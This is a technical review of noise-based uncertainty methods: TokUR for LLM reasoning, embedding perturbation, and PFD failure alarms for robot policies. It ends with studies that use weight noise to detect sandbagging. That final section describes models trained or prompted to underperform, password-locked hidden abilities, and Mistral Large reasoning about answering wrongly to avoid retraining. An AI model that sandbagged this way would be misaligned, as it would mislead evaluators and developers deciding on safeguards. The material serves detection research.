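In the paper's main comparison, TokUR beats the best rival on MATH500 by about 9 points (80.6 to 71.8), but TokUR's token scores are summed while those for log-likelihood, Self-Certainty and DeepConf are averaged. Summing makes longer answers score as more uncertain, and these models' longer answers were more often wrong. Log-likelihood, which uses no weight noise, rises from 55.4 to 79.4 when summed, and answer length alone reaches 76.3. Zhang and colleagues report these figures in an ablation and acknowledge that length gives a favourable bias. The larger Llama shows the same pattern on MATH500, where TokUR's epistemic score reaches 82.9 and summed log-likelihood reaches 81.4.

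Averaging per token removes most of the effect of length. With this averaging, TokUR's total uncertainty is practically the same as the original model's entropy, so the noise adds almost nothing to it. The epistemic part beats entropy by 4 to 6 points on the two harder sets but trails it by 5 on GSM8K. On all three sets, it is well behind Self-Certainty and DeepConf, which don't need noisy copies of the model.

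On the Qwen models, the aleatoric score was consistently the best of the three TokUR scores, and the epistemic score was 3 to 8 points lower. This doesn't fit well with the paper's emphasis on epistemic uncertainty as the sign of a bad solution.

Some of the AUROC may also come from separating hard problems from easy ones. To check this, Zhang and colleagues sorted 5,500 questions by how often the smaller Qwen model failed them in ten attempts, and had the small Llama answer them. Wrong answers had higher uncertainty than right ones at every level of difficulty. The AUROC stayed above 50 but tended to fall as the questions got harder.

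Results outside mathematics were mixed. On one kind of logic puzzle, all three TokUR scores reached about 71, while the four competing methods scored below 48. On programming problems, TokUR was no better than DeepConf. In a test of factual writing, 52% of the model's claims were correct overall. Keeping only the half of the responses with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty raised this to 62%, but keeping the half with the lowest epistemic uncertainty lowered it to 45%. Missing factual knowledge is a standard example of what epistemic uncertainty should reflect, so this result is evidence against treating the epistemic score as a measure of ignorance.

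### Choosing among candidate solutions

A model can also write many solutions to one problem and use TokUR's scores to choose among them. Zhang and colleagues kept the best-scoring tenth of the solutions and took the most common answer among those. Here they averaged the scores over each solution's tokens, so solution length gave TokUR less of an advantage.

With 16 candidates per problem, the small Llama scored 28.3% on MATH500 using the epistemic score, compared with 26.4% using log-likelihood and 25.6% with a single solution. On GSM8K the figures were 50.4%, 47.1% and 44.4%. With 256 candidates, the lead over log-likelihood shrank to about one percentage point on both sets. TokUR also improved results slightly when it scored partial solutions and the program continued the promising ones.

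Keeping a tenth of 16 candidates leaves only one or two, and the comparison omits a simple majority vote over all 16, which could be a stronger baseline. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the 8-billion-weight Llama on two sets of 100 competition problems. A vote among ten solutions raised its accuracy from 33% to 43% on one set and from 46% to 57% on the other. In the TokUR experiments, choosing from 16 solutions raised the same model's accuracy on MATH500 from 48.6% to 52.4%. The problems and sampling settings differ, but the difference between these gains is large enough that the omission matters.

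### Whether the noise approximates a posterior

Zhang and colleagues describe the distribution of noisy weights as an approximate posterior. But the training data determine only the trained table W₀ and, through it, U, not the width of the noise, so the spread need not shrink as data accumulate. The same is true of fixed-rate dropout.

The data don't determine the shape of TokUR's noise either. TokUR puts equal noise on the eight strongest output patterns of each table, regardless of how tightly the data constrain them, whereas SCOD allows only small movements in directions that affect the training predictions.

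The paper justifies low-rank noise by its efficiency, by how well it preserves the original model's performance, and by its success in earlier work. The earlier work is Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, which shares several authors with the TokUR paper. Their method perturbs an adapter, a small low-rank addition to a model's weights that engineers train for a particular task. It chooses σ by a search:

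maximise σ
subject to |loss with noise − loss without noise| ≤ tolerance.

The program measures the loss on familiar data, such as the examples used to train the adapter. In the main setting, the tolerance is 0.3% of the original loss. Shi and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to a generalised form of variational inference under certain conditions, including that the loss curves upwards as σ rises from zero. The data therefore influence the width of the noise, but only through a single number for the whole adapter, and that number depends on the tolerance.

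TokUR uses the same form of noise but takes σ as an input instead of searching for it. Zhang and colleagues set σ after comparing how well different values separated right answers from wrong ones, and the equivalence proof doesn't cover a σ chosen this way. They also prove that the uncertainty summed over tokens equals the uncertainty about the question, on average over randomly drawn answers. But this proof takes the noise distribution as given, so it doesn't establish that the distribution resembles the posterior.

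Drawing fresh noise at every token takes the method further from the usual Bayesian picture, in which one unknown set of weights applies to the whole answer. Suppose two models fit the data equally well, but a certain constant is 4 in one and 9 in the other. If a solution uses the constant ten times, its first appearance shows which model is right and the other nine add no information, so the total epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit. If a model is drawn afresh for each token, every appearance adds 1 bit, for a total of 10 bits.

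Zhang and colleagues argue that keeping the same noise throughout is incompatible with generating text token by token. They tested that version anyway on MATH500, and fresh noise led to better choices among candidate solutions for all three kinds of uncertainty. This is a practical reason to prefer fresh noise, but it doesn't mean that fresh noise approximates the posterior better.

One finding does support splitting the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less probable tokens more often, markedly increased the aleatoric part and hardly changed the epistemic part. This is the expected pattern, because more randomness in the choice of words shouldn't change how much is unknown about the weights.

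Methods with a better claim to be Bayesian don't necessarily give more useful results. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared several Bayesian methods for adapters, including the one by Shi and colleagues but not TokUR. It found that simple temperature scaling was often competitive with these methods on the multiple-choice tests common in this field.

It seems more accurate to call TokUR's epistemic score a measure of sensitivity to one kind of weight noise. It may still help find errors. In one of the paper's examples, the model subtracted 9,600 from 7,200 instead of the reverse, and its uncertainty rose sharply at that point. But Zhang and colleagues selected such examples by hand and didn't measure how often a peak in uncertainty coincides with the first mistake.

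### Perturbing embeddings to locate uncertain steps

Wen and colleagues did measure this, and proposed a rival method that adds noise to the embeddings instead of the weights. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer. The noise changes the input, as rewording a prompt does, but is too small to turn one word into another.

One example is a puzzle about footballers who swap positions. The model wrongly wrote that Claire is now "left" midfielder, giving "left" a probability of 0.773 and the correct word, "right", 0.222. It later began a sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252, but "After" or "Now" would have worked just as well. Going by probability alone, "At" looks more doubtful than "left". A small perturbation of the embeddings hardly changed the probability of "At" (to 0.248), but it lowered "left" to 0.696 and raised "right"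 to 0.295.

The random version of the method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every embedding in the question and the answer, and repeats this 20 times. The score for a token is the variance of its log-probability. For weak noise,

score ≈ σ² × ‖g‖²,

where g lists how fast the token's log-probability changes with each number in the earlier embeddings. Changing σ therefore rescales all the scores equally, as with weak weight noise. The adversarial version makes one deliberate change. It moves every embedding number by a small fixed amount in the direction that makes the whole answer less probable, and the score is the resulting fall in each token's log-probability.

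To test the scores, Wen and colleagues collected solutions that contained mistakes, treated each sentence as a step, and had GPT-5.6 label the first wrong step in each solution. A human inspector checked 180 of these labels and agreed with 93.9%. Each step received the score of its highest-scoring token. The table shows how often the first wrong step was among the highest-scoring 10% of steps, for 300 solutions per column. CCP is a probability-based method that discounts alternatives with the same meaning.

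| Score | Llama, maths | Qwen, maths | Mistral, maths | Llama, logic | Qwen, logic | Mistral, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 20% | 23% | 14% | 18% | 25% | 13% |
| CCP | 20% | 31% | 21% | 27% | 30% | 20% |
| TokUR, epistemic | 27% | 26% | 28% | 27% | 29% | 25% |
| Random embedding noise | 40% | 33% | 31% | 33% | 38% | 28% |
| Adversarial embedding change | 45% | 35% | 34% | 42% | 40% | 35% |

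TokUR beat entropy in every column, although its lead with Qwen was small. Solution length could explain the earlier results but not this one, because this test compares steps within a single solution. A long sentence has more chances to contain a high-scoring token, but that affects entropy too. The adversarial change did best throughout, but still missed the first wrong step more than half the time.

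The comparison doesn't show that noise works better in embeddings than in weights, because the two methods are scored differently. TokUR's score measures how much the copies disagree about all possible next tokens, while the embedding scores track only the token that the model wrote. Weight noise might do better if it were scored the same way. Wen and colleagues also tuned TokUR for this task and found that a σ of 0.001 worked best, a hundred times smaller than the original setting. If the weak-noise rule held over the whole range, the epistemic estimates would be ten thousand times smaller.

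To find correct steps that the model might easily have got wrong, they next had it rewrite each high-scoring step ten times from the same starting point and counted the errors. With Llama on mathematics, the riskiest step that the adversarial score picked out in each solution went wrong 31% of the time on average, compared with 23% for TokUR. The embedding scores therefore detect some instability even where the written solution contains no mistake.

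The practical benefit was smaller. GPT-5.6 reviewed the high-scoring steps in doubtful solutions, and the original model then revised its work. When a tenth of the steps were selected, Llama's accuracy on one set of 100 problems reached 51% with the adversarial score and 46% with TokUR. When a fifth were selected, it reached 54% with the adversarial score, 53% with TokUR and 54% with the tokens' ordinary log-probabilities.

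The embedding scores take little time to compute. Llama took 12.8 seconds on average to write a response, and scoring it added 0.9 seconds with random noise or 0.3 with the adversarial change. But both methods, like TokUR, need access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't apply them to closed commercial models. The largest model in either paper had 27 billion weights. Wen and colleagues left TokUR out of their tests on newer models because adapting it would have taken considerable work.

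Both embedding scores did much worse on factual errors. For false claims in celebrity biographies, their AUROC was 0.58 to 0.68, while a method that compares several complete responses reached 0.78 to 0.89. Wen and colleagues suggest that factual errors may arise differently from reasoning errors, because a false claim often has little connection to the preceding text. A small change to that text may therefore have little effect on the claim's probability.

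## Weight noise as a failure alarm for robot policies

A language model gives a probability for every token it writes, so scores based on those probabilities are an alternative to TokUR. Many models that control robots don't give probabilities. Their mistakes can also break things, so a warning is most useful while there is still time to stop the robot.

### Models that output movements

A vision-language-action model receives camera images, the robot's state (such as its joint angles) and a written instruction. It returns a short series of movements called an action chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, and the model then computes the next one from new images. Roboticists call a rule for choosing movements a policy.

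Some of these models write each movement as a token, so they do give probabilities. OpenVLA-OFT computes the movements directly and returns only the numbers. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, uses flow matching, which starts from a list of random numbers x and turns it into a chunk in small steps of size Δt:

new x = x + Δt · u(x, t).

At each step, the network computes the velocity u, the direction and speed of the change. Suppose the action is a single number and the starting noise is −0.4. If the velocity is always 0.5, ten steps of 0.1 bring the number to 0.1. Different starting noise can lead to a different action, which is useful when a task allows several good movements. But the procedure doesn't give the probability of the resulting action. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, note that this probability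 can be calculated in principle, but that doing so takes too much computation for so many numbers.

### Five variants of one policy

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use weight noise instead. Their method, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), compares the original policy with four copies that have low-rank noise in their weights. For a weight table with d inputs, the noise is

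ΔW = (σ ÷ √d) A Bᵀ,

where A and B are tables of independent random numbers with 64 columns each. TokUR takes its output patterns from the trained weights, but here both tables are random. The scaling also differs, so the two methods' values of σ aren't comparable. In π0.5, Lee and Har perturb the part that processes the images and the instruction, and leave the part that generates the movements unchanged.

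All five variants start from the same random numbers, so any difference between their chunks comes from the weights. In simulation, a chunk has ten movements of seven numbers each: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. If the variants output 0.10, 0.11, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.10 for one of these 70 numbers, the mean is 0.10 and the variance is 0.00004. If they output 0.10, 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.00, the mean is still 0.10, but the variance is 500 times larger, at 0.02. The chunk's score is the average of the 70 variances. The robot executes only the original policy's movements, so the noise can't make it perform worse.

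Each copy keeps the same noise for a whole episode (one attempt at a task), whereas TokUR draws fresh noise at every token. Lee and Har do this so that each copy represents one consistent alternative policy. If the noise adds a constant error to the velocity, the errors add up over the steps within a single chunk, whereas independent errors would partly cancel, making the variance a tenth as large with ten steps and a hundredth as large with a hundred. Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coherent Moment Propagation* that an earlier method, BayesDiff, underestimates the variance in this way. In their robot simulations, BayesDiff recovered only 6% to 23% of the correct variance.

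Keeping the same noise from one chunk to the next matters less. The noisy copies never control the robot, so drawing fresh noise for each chunk would give the same score on average and make it depend less on a few random draws.

PFD then averages the scores of the last five chunks, and the highest average during a run is its overall score. One chunk with a score of 0.02 after four with 0.00004 gives an average of about 0.004, while averaging over a whole run of 50 chunks would reduce the same spike to about 0.0004. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also takes the maximum over short windows, because failed runs can look normal apart from brief spikes just before the failure.

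### A threshold from successful runs

To turn the score into an alarm, Lee and Har use conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vovk and collaborators developed over decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). They record N successful runs under familiar conditions, sort the runs' scores, and set the threshold at the kth smallest, where

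k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

and α is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms. With 50 runs and an α of 0.05, this gives 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, so k is 49 and the threshold is the second-highest score.

If the next successful run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the top two places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 2/51, or about 4%. This limit would hold even if the scores were random numbers, so it doesn't guarantee that the alarm catches any failures.

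Lee and Har acknowledge that the guarantee also doesn't cover shifted conditions. If a new table surface raises the scores of successful runs too, false alarms can become much more common. The threshold is practical to set because it doesn't require failed runs, which can be dangerous to collect on a real robot. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on a detector called SAFE, which does need failed runs because it learns from the policy's internal signals in runs labelled as successes or failures.

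### The test on LIBERO-PRO

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that its test tasks are the training tasks with barely visible changes to the starting positions. Policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time had often memorised movements. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, a policy still reached for its usual place. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" hardly changed the movements.

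Their benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, changes the tasks more substantially. Lee and Har used three of its shifts, which change the objects' positions, their appearance, or the surroundings. They applied each shift to four suites of ten tasks and ran π0.5 on each of the 12 combinations 500 times, for 6,000 runs in total.

They compared PFD with four other scores. Sampling runs the unaltered policy with five different sets of starting noise and measures the variance of the resulting actions. ACE (action-chunk entropy) uses the same samples but measures the entropy of the planned gripper positions. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to imitate a random network on familiar runs, and treats poor imitation as a sign of unfamiliar input. PCA-KMeans measures the distance from the current activations to the nearest cluster of familiar ones. The table gives each score's AUROC for telling failed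 runs from successful ones. It omits PCA-KMeans, which had the lowest average (0.625).

| Suite | Shift | Runs that succeeded | RND | ACE | Sampling | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Position | 43.8% | 0.815 | 0.837 | 0.943 | 0.961 |
| Object | Position | 21.0% | 0.604 | 0.428 | 0.484 | 0.640 |
| Goal | Position | 32.8% | 0.859 | 0.885 | 0.848 | 0.891 |
| LIBERO-10 | Position | 11.0% | 0.614 | 0.911 | 0.819 | 0.852 |
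| Spatial | Surroundings | 42.2% | 0.927 | 0.888 | 0.794 | 0.823 |
| Object | Surroundings | 75.8% | 0.559 | 0.779 | 0.775 | 0.803 |
| Goal | Surroundings | 51.6% | 0.832 | 0.906 | 0.736 | 0.874 |
| LIBERO-10 | Surroundings | 70.8% | 0.747 | 0.921 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Spatial | Appearance | 97.8% | 0.968 | 0.844 | 0.877 | 0.947 |
| Object | Appearance | 93.6% | 0.630 | 0.848 | 0.948 | 0.958 |
| Goal | Appearance | 84.8% | 0.732 | 0.951 | 0.856 | 0.892 |
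| LIBERO-10 | Appearance | 66.6% | 0.542 | 0.914 | 0.849 | 0.878 |
| Average | | | 0.736 | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.866 |

PFD has the highest average, but PFD and ACE each came first in five of the 12 rows. PFD had the highest average for shifts in position (0.84) and appearance (0.92), while ACE had the highest for shifts in surroundings (0.87, against 0.84 for PFD). Much of PFD's overall lead over ACE comes from the Object suite with shifted positions, where PFD itself scored only 0.640. Without that row, PFD averages 0.886 and ACE 0.880. Some rows also include few failures, such as the Spatial suite with altered appearance, which had only 11.

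Lee and Har don't explain the weak result on the Object suite. Memorised movements could be one reason, since all five variants may reach for an object's old position and agree on the wrong movement. The alarm can still catch such a failure. In one run on the Spatial suite, the robot put a bowl where the plate had stood during training, and PFD's score crossed the threshold before the failure.

AUROC covers every possible threshold, but an alarm uses only one, so Lee and Har also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm. PFD averaged 0.760, sampling 0.712 and ACE 0.706. On the Goal suite with shifted positions, PFD had a slightly higher AUROC than ACE but a lower balanced accuracy (0.793 versus 0.814). On LIBERO-10 with altered appearance, PFD had an AUROC of 0.878 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.689, so a threshold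 chosen from familiar runs didn't work well on the shifted ones.

Lee and Har's scoring method probably makes all the methods look better. A successful run ends when the robot finishes the task, but a failed one usually continues until the time limit and so has more chances to produce a high maximum, much as longer answers had higher summed scores in the TokUR experiments. Lee and Har don't report how well run length alone would detect failures. PFD's alarms came on average 56% of the way through the failed runs it detected, when many successful runs may already have ended. Sampling's alarms came at 49% on average, but the two averages cover different sets of suites.

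### Varying the model or the sampling noise

PFD changes the weights and keeps the starting noise fixed, while sampling does the opposite. Both use five chunks and the same variance formula, time window and method of setting the threshold, so comparing them isolates the source of the variation. PFD had the higher AUROC in all 12 rows, by between 0.010 and 0.156. With two chunks instead of five, it still had the higher average AUROC, 0.852 to 0.806.

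Lee and Har interpret the difference through a standard formula for the variance of an action a, where θ stands for the weights:

Var(a) = E_θ[ Var(a | θ) ] + Var_θ( E[a | θ] ).

The first term is the variation in actions that remains when the weights are fixed, and it is usually treated as aleatoric. Sampling actions from the policy estimates this term for the original weights. The second term is epistemic and measures how much the average action varies between plausible models.

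PFD doesn't quite measure the second term, because it compares single actions rather than averages over many starting noises. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left (−1) or the right (+1), and every variant chooses each side half the time. The average action is 0 for every variant, so the epistemic term is zero. But if the chosen starting noise is close to the boundary between the two choices, a slight change in the weights can switch the side. Three variants might output −1 and two +1, giving a variance of 0.96. PFD would then indicate strong disagreement, although all the variants have the same distribution of actions.

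Sampled actions can also vary widely when several of them are good, and Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) designed ACE to address this problem in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. On LIBERO-PRO, replacing the variance of the samples with ACE's entropy raised the average AUROC from 0.814 to 0.843, a gain more than half as large as the one from switching to weight noise. How the variation is summarized therefore matters as well as its source, and the results don't show that epistemic scores generally predict failure better than aleatoric ones.

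### Noise strength and the real robot

Lee and Har chose the noise strength σ that best separated failures from successes on the ordinary LIBERO-10 tasks. This was 0.6 for π0.5, with an AUROC of 0.892, and 0.05 for OpenVLA-OFT, with an AUROC of 0.958. They kept 0.6 for all the shifted suites. PFD needs no extra training, and its threshold can be set without failed runs, but choosing σ requires them. Tuning σ also gave PFD some advantage over sampling, which had no equivalent setting.

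For a real-robot trial, they fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations of an arm putting a green cup in a box. They then tested σ on 20 successful and 10 failed runs:

| σ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.740 | 0.655 | 0.400 |

The best value was 0.1, a sixth of the setting for the same kind of model in simulation. At half the simulation setting, the score was worse than guessing. A tester who moves PFD to a new robot will probably have to tune it again, which requires some failed runs. The scores are also imprecise with only ten failures. With 200 pairs of failed and successful runs, the difference between 0.750 and 0.740 is two pairs.

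The main trial used a black cup, which the robot hadn't seen in the demonstrations. The robot succeeded in 30 runs and failed in 20. PFD had an AUROC of 0.862 and a balanced accuracy of 0.825, ahead of sampling (0.803 and 0.800) and ACE (0.716 and 0.725). RND was clearly better, at 0.948 and 0.908. Lee and Har suggest that with one task and a constrained scene, unfamiliar input may be more closely related to failure. They computed all the scores from recorded inputs after the runs, so the trial didn't test whether an alarm would have let someone stop the robot in time.

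Lee and Har didn't compare PFD with separately trained policies, but Römer and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026. Their score measures how much two models' flow-matching velocities differ. On real robots, two trained models gave a balanced accuracy of 0.70, and one model plus a copy with weight noise gave 0.68 for the same amount of computation. Four trained models reached 0.78 but used more computation. Weight noise was at least 14 percentage points better than ACE, which had done much better on LIBERO-PRO, so the ranking of these methods depends heavily on the setting.

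The noisy copy added 29 milliseconds to each decision, compared with 251 for the four-model version. The other methods that Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues timed on π0.5, which also work from a single trained policy, all took at least half a second per decision. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses no noisy copies. It combines a Mahalanobis distance with a check on whether successive chunks agree, and reports that this often beats methods that need more computation.

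### Checking an alarm and checking a claim about ignorance

A tester can check a failure alarm by letting the robot finish and recording whether it succeeded. No comparable label exists for epistemic uncertainty. The true posterior can't feasibly be computed for a network of this size, and a run's outcome doesn't show whether the training data was enough to determine what the robot should do. For example, a robot can drop a cup because the cup is slippery, or succeed in a kitchen unlike any in its training data.

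Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, found only a loose connection between unfamiliar inputs and failure. They altered the instructions, images and scenes given to a smaller policy, SmolVLA, and scored how far each input lay from the training demonstrations. The score detected some alterations almost perfectly, but some of these lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points while others caused complete failure.

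They also found that a score can correlate with gaps in the training data without measuring epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of a single policy's actions doesn't compare models, but before the policy had demonstrations of every task, this entropy tended to be higher for tasks with fewer demonstrations, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Once every task had some demonstrations, the correlation fell to 0.21, while the correlation for a two-policy ensemble was still 0.82.

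Even a check against outcomes can overstate how well a score identifies failures. Lee and Har calculate AUROC over all ten tasks in a suite, so part of it may come from separating difficult tasks from easy ones, as with TokUR. When Keller and colleagues compared attempts within each task, the two-policy ensemble's AUROC was only 0.55. However, the ensemble scored just the starting scene, whereas PFD scores the whole run. The black-cup trial had only one task, so differences between tasks can't explain PFD's result there.

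Adding demonstrations of the situations where the variants disagree, retraining the policy and measuring the disagreement again would test the epistemic interpretation more directly. Lee and Har didn't try this. The added demonstrations should reduce epistemic uncertainty, but PFD's disagreement, like TokUR's, need not fall.

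## Weight noise as a check on capability and safety evaluations

TokUR and PFD treat a change in output under weight noise as a sign of uncertainty. Other researchers add the same kind of noise but measure only the model's test score. The noise should lower the score, so a rise suggests that the model had an ability its original score didn't reflect.

Hidden ability matters most in evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or knowledge of biological weapons. Developers and governments use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a model scores well below its real ability, a developer may release it with too few safeguards.

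### Sandbagging and the case for noise

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, use the term whether the underperformance comes from the developer or the model itself. A developer might want to avoid regulation, and a model might underperform to avoid retraining.

They expected noise to affect honest and sandbagging models differently. If a model already shows its full ability, noise should almost never improve its score substantially. If it is sandbagging, noise may disrupt whatever makes it answer wrongly before destroying its ability to answer correctly. The score would then rise under moderate noise and collapse under strong noise.

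To test this, they added Gaussian noise to a model's weights at 100 strengths, with σ from 0.0001 to 0.01, and repeated the sweep with five random seeds. Above 0.01 the models became incoherent. The result is the improvement ratio

φ = m ÷ b,

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score of any noisy copy. A model that scores 30% without noise and 45% at best with it has a ratio of 1.5.

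They produced underperformance in three ways:

- Prompting tells the model to get many answers wrong.
- Password-locking fine-tunes a model to answer like a much weaker one unless the prompt contains a password.
- An incentive gives the model a reason to fail. The researchers asked Mistral Large, a model with over 100 billion weights, to do its best. But it also saw a developer's note stating that a score above 5% in arithmetic would lead to retraining that removed the skill.

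The table gives some of the results. AI2 is a set of school science questions, and WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The normal version is the same model given an ordinary prompt, the password, or a note that rewards high scores.

| Model | Test | Source of underperformance | Ratio, normal | Ratio, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | AI2 | Prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
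| Llama 3 8B | WMDP | Prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | Prompt | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU | Prompt | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| Mistral 7B | WMDP | Password | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GSM8K | Password | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large | GSM8K | Incentive | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The sandbagging version had the higher ratio in every combination of model and test. A simple classifier given only the ratios told the two versions apart with 96% accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on. Using a single seed was less reliable, since the sandbagging version's ratio from one seed exceeded the normal version's highest ratio 82% of the time overall, but only 58% on GSM8K.

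Some of the largest ratios are less impressive than they look. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 means its score without noise was below 10%, when guessing would get about 25%. A model has to recognise right answers to avoid them so consistently, so a tester would have been suspicious without adding any noise. Noise that merely made the answers random would also raise a score from 10% to 25%, a ratio of 2.5. The results for Llama and Mistral on multiple-choice tests are more convincing. Their prompts told them to get about three quarters of the answers wrong, roughly as many as guessing would, so random answers wouldn't have raised their scores much.

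Luck also raises the ratio, because m is the best of 500 scores. Suppose an honest but weak model guesses on 100 questions with four options each. It gets 25 right on average, but the best of 100 independent attempts would typically be about 36, a ratio of 1.4. Five of the sandbagging ratios are lower. Luck probably has a smaller effect in practice, because noisy copies of one model don't answer independently. No normal model had a ratio above 1.14, but the normal models started from higher scores, which left them less room to improve. A model that starts at 90% can't have a ratio above 1.11. Tice and colleagues compared each sandbagging model with its own full-strength version. A tester who doesn't know whether a model is sandbagging needs to compare it with an equally weak honest model instead.

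The Mistral Large experiment is the most realistic, because nobody told the model to underperform. Without noise, it got 67% of 30 problems right, and its written reasoning included plans to answer wrongly to stay below the threshold. Two noisy copies got all 30 right and never mentioned the note. However, even without noise, the model returned to full performance when the researchers deleted a phrase about the answers being monitored from the prompt. This was also their only example of a model sandbagging without being told to.

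*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a small independent reproduction done as a course project, found the effect for only some random seeds. Its author told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to underperform on 350 GSM8K problems and tried ten seeds at five noise levels. The model usually underperformed by skipping the step-by-step reasoning that the prompt had asked for and answering immediately. Its accuracy under noise was strongly correlated with how often it still skipped the reasoning, so the noise seems to have raised the score largely by getting the model to reason step by step. In some cases, weak noise lowered the score and a stronger version of the same noise raised it, although the author wasn't certain that the code kept the noise pattern the same. If it did, a tester who tries only one strength could miss the effect.

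### The auditing game

A one-line instruction may be much easier to disrupt than a habit trained into the weights. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tried noise on models trained to sandbag. In their main experiment, a red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to find those two without knowing how the red team had trained any of them.

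Both sandbagging models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that the red team had trained to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar did this on many kinds of task unless a password came first. Oak did it only on hacking exercises, and its "password" was indenting the list of available tools by two spaces instead of four. The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase, and two after the rules allowed it to train the models.

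The blue team didn't use noise. The researchers tried it only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging and on which tasks, so a good result wouldn't have shown that a tester without that knowledge could succeed. They used low-rank noise and first confirmed that it worked on models prompted to underperform, for which the ratio was typically about 2.

The effect was much weaker on Cedar and Oak. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the spread around each average (0.116 and 0.076) is larger than the gap between them. Cedar's ratio reached 1.25 on two tasks, but noise also raised its score, often by slightly less, after the password had unlocked the model.

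The ratios are low partly because these models had less hidden performance than the prompted ones. The table shows what the ratio would be if noise recovered all of the hidden performance. The last column gives the score after the researchers trained the model on one correct solution written by a stronger model. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of reasoning problems, and Intercode CTF is the set of hacking exercises.

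| Model and task | Without password | With password | Ratio for full recovery | After training on one solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard | 75% | 90% | 1.20 | 92% |
| Cedar, GPQA Diamond | 37% | 45% | 1.22 | 54% |
| Cedar, Intercode CTF | 31% | 58% | 1.87 | 59% |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 1.63 | 100% |
| Oak, Intercode CTF | 28% | 41% | 1.46 | 64% |

Cedar's ratio of 1.25 on BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond would therefore amount to full recovery if the noise experiments started from similar scores. Elsewhere, the noise fell well short of full recovery. Full recovery on all five rows would require an average ratio of about 1.5.

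The paper's account of Oak is also inconsistent. According to the main text, Oak sandbags only on the hacking exercises, but an appendix presents its strong improvement at tic-tac-toe under noise as a case of sandbagging. If the main text is right, the tic-tac-toe result is a false alarm, even though it looks like one of the method's clearest successes.

### Improvement without deception

Taylor and colleagues then compared each improvement ratio with the model's shortfall, meaning how far its score without noise fell below the original Llama 3.3 70B's on the same task. The correlation was 0.74. The trend was almost the same with the password as without it, even though models given the password weren't holding anything back and any shortfall was a side effect of the fine-tuning.

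So noise seems to reveal under-elicitation, where a model has an ability that its usual answers don't show, for whatever reason. Suppose the original model scores 80% and two fine-tuned versions both score 60%. The developer trained one to hide its ability and accidentally damaged the other by training it on badly formatted answers. If noise raises both scores to 66%, the ratio of the score with noise to the score without it is 1.1 for both, and the tester can't tell which model is sandbagging.

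The correlation may be somewhat inflated, because the score without noise is subtracted to calculate the shortfall and is also the divisor in the ratio. A score that is low by chance therefore raises both. The inflation wouldn't help a tester detect sandbagging, because scores that are low by chance would also cause false alarms.

More recent work casts doubt on the assumption that noise hardly ever improves an honest model. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola argue that many small changes to a large pretrained model's weights make it better at particular tasks. They randomly change the weights of models that nobody had trained to hide anything, keep the copies that score best and take a majority vote among them. They report that this is competitive with standard methods of further training.

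*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tests how many of the improvements are real. It made 300 noisy copies of each of 18 models, kept the 20 with the best GSM8K scores and tested those on new problems. For 12 of the models, some of the 20 still beat the original, but on average only a fifth of the selected copies did. Honest models can therefore improve under noise, and many apparent improvements are probably luck. Both problems can affect a ratio based on the best of 500 scores.

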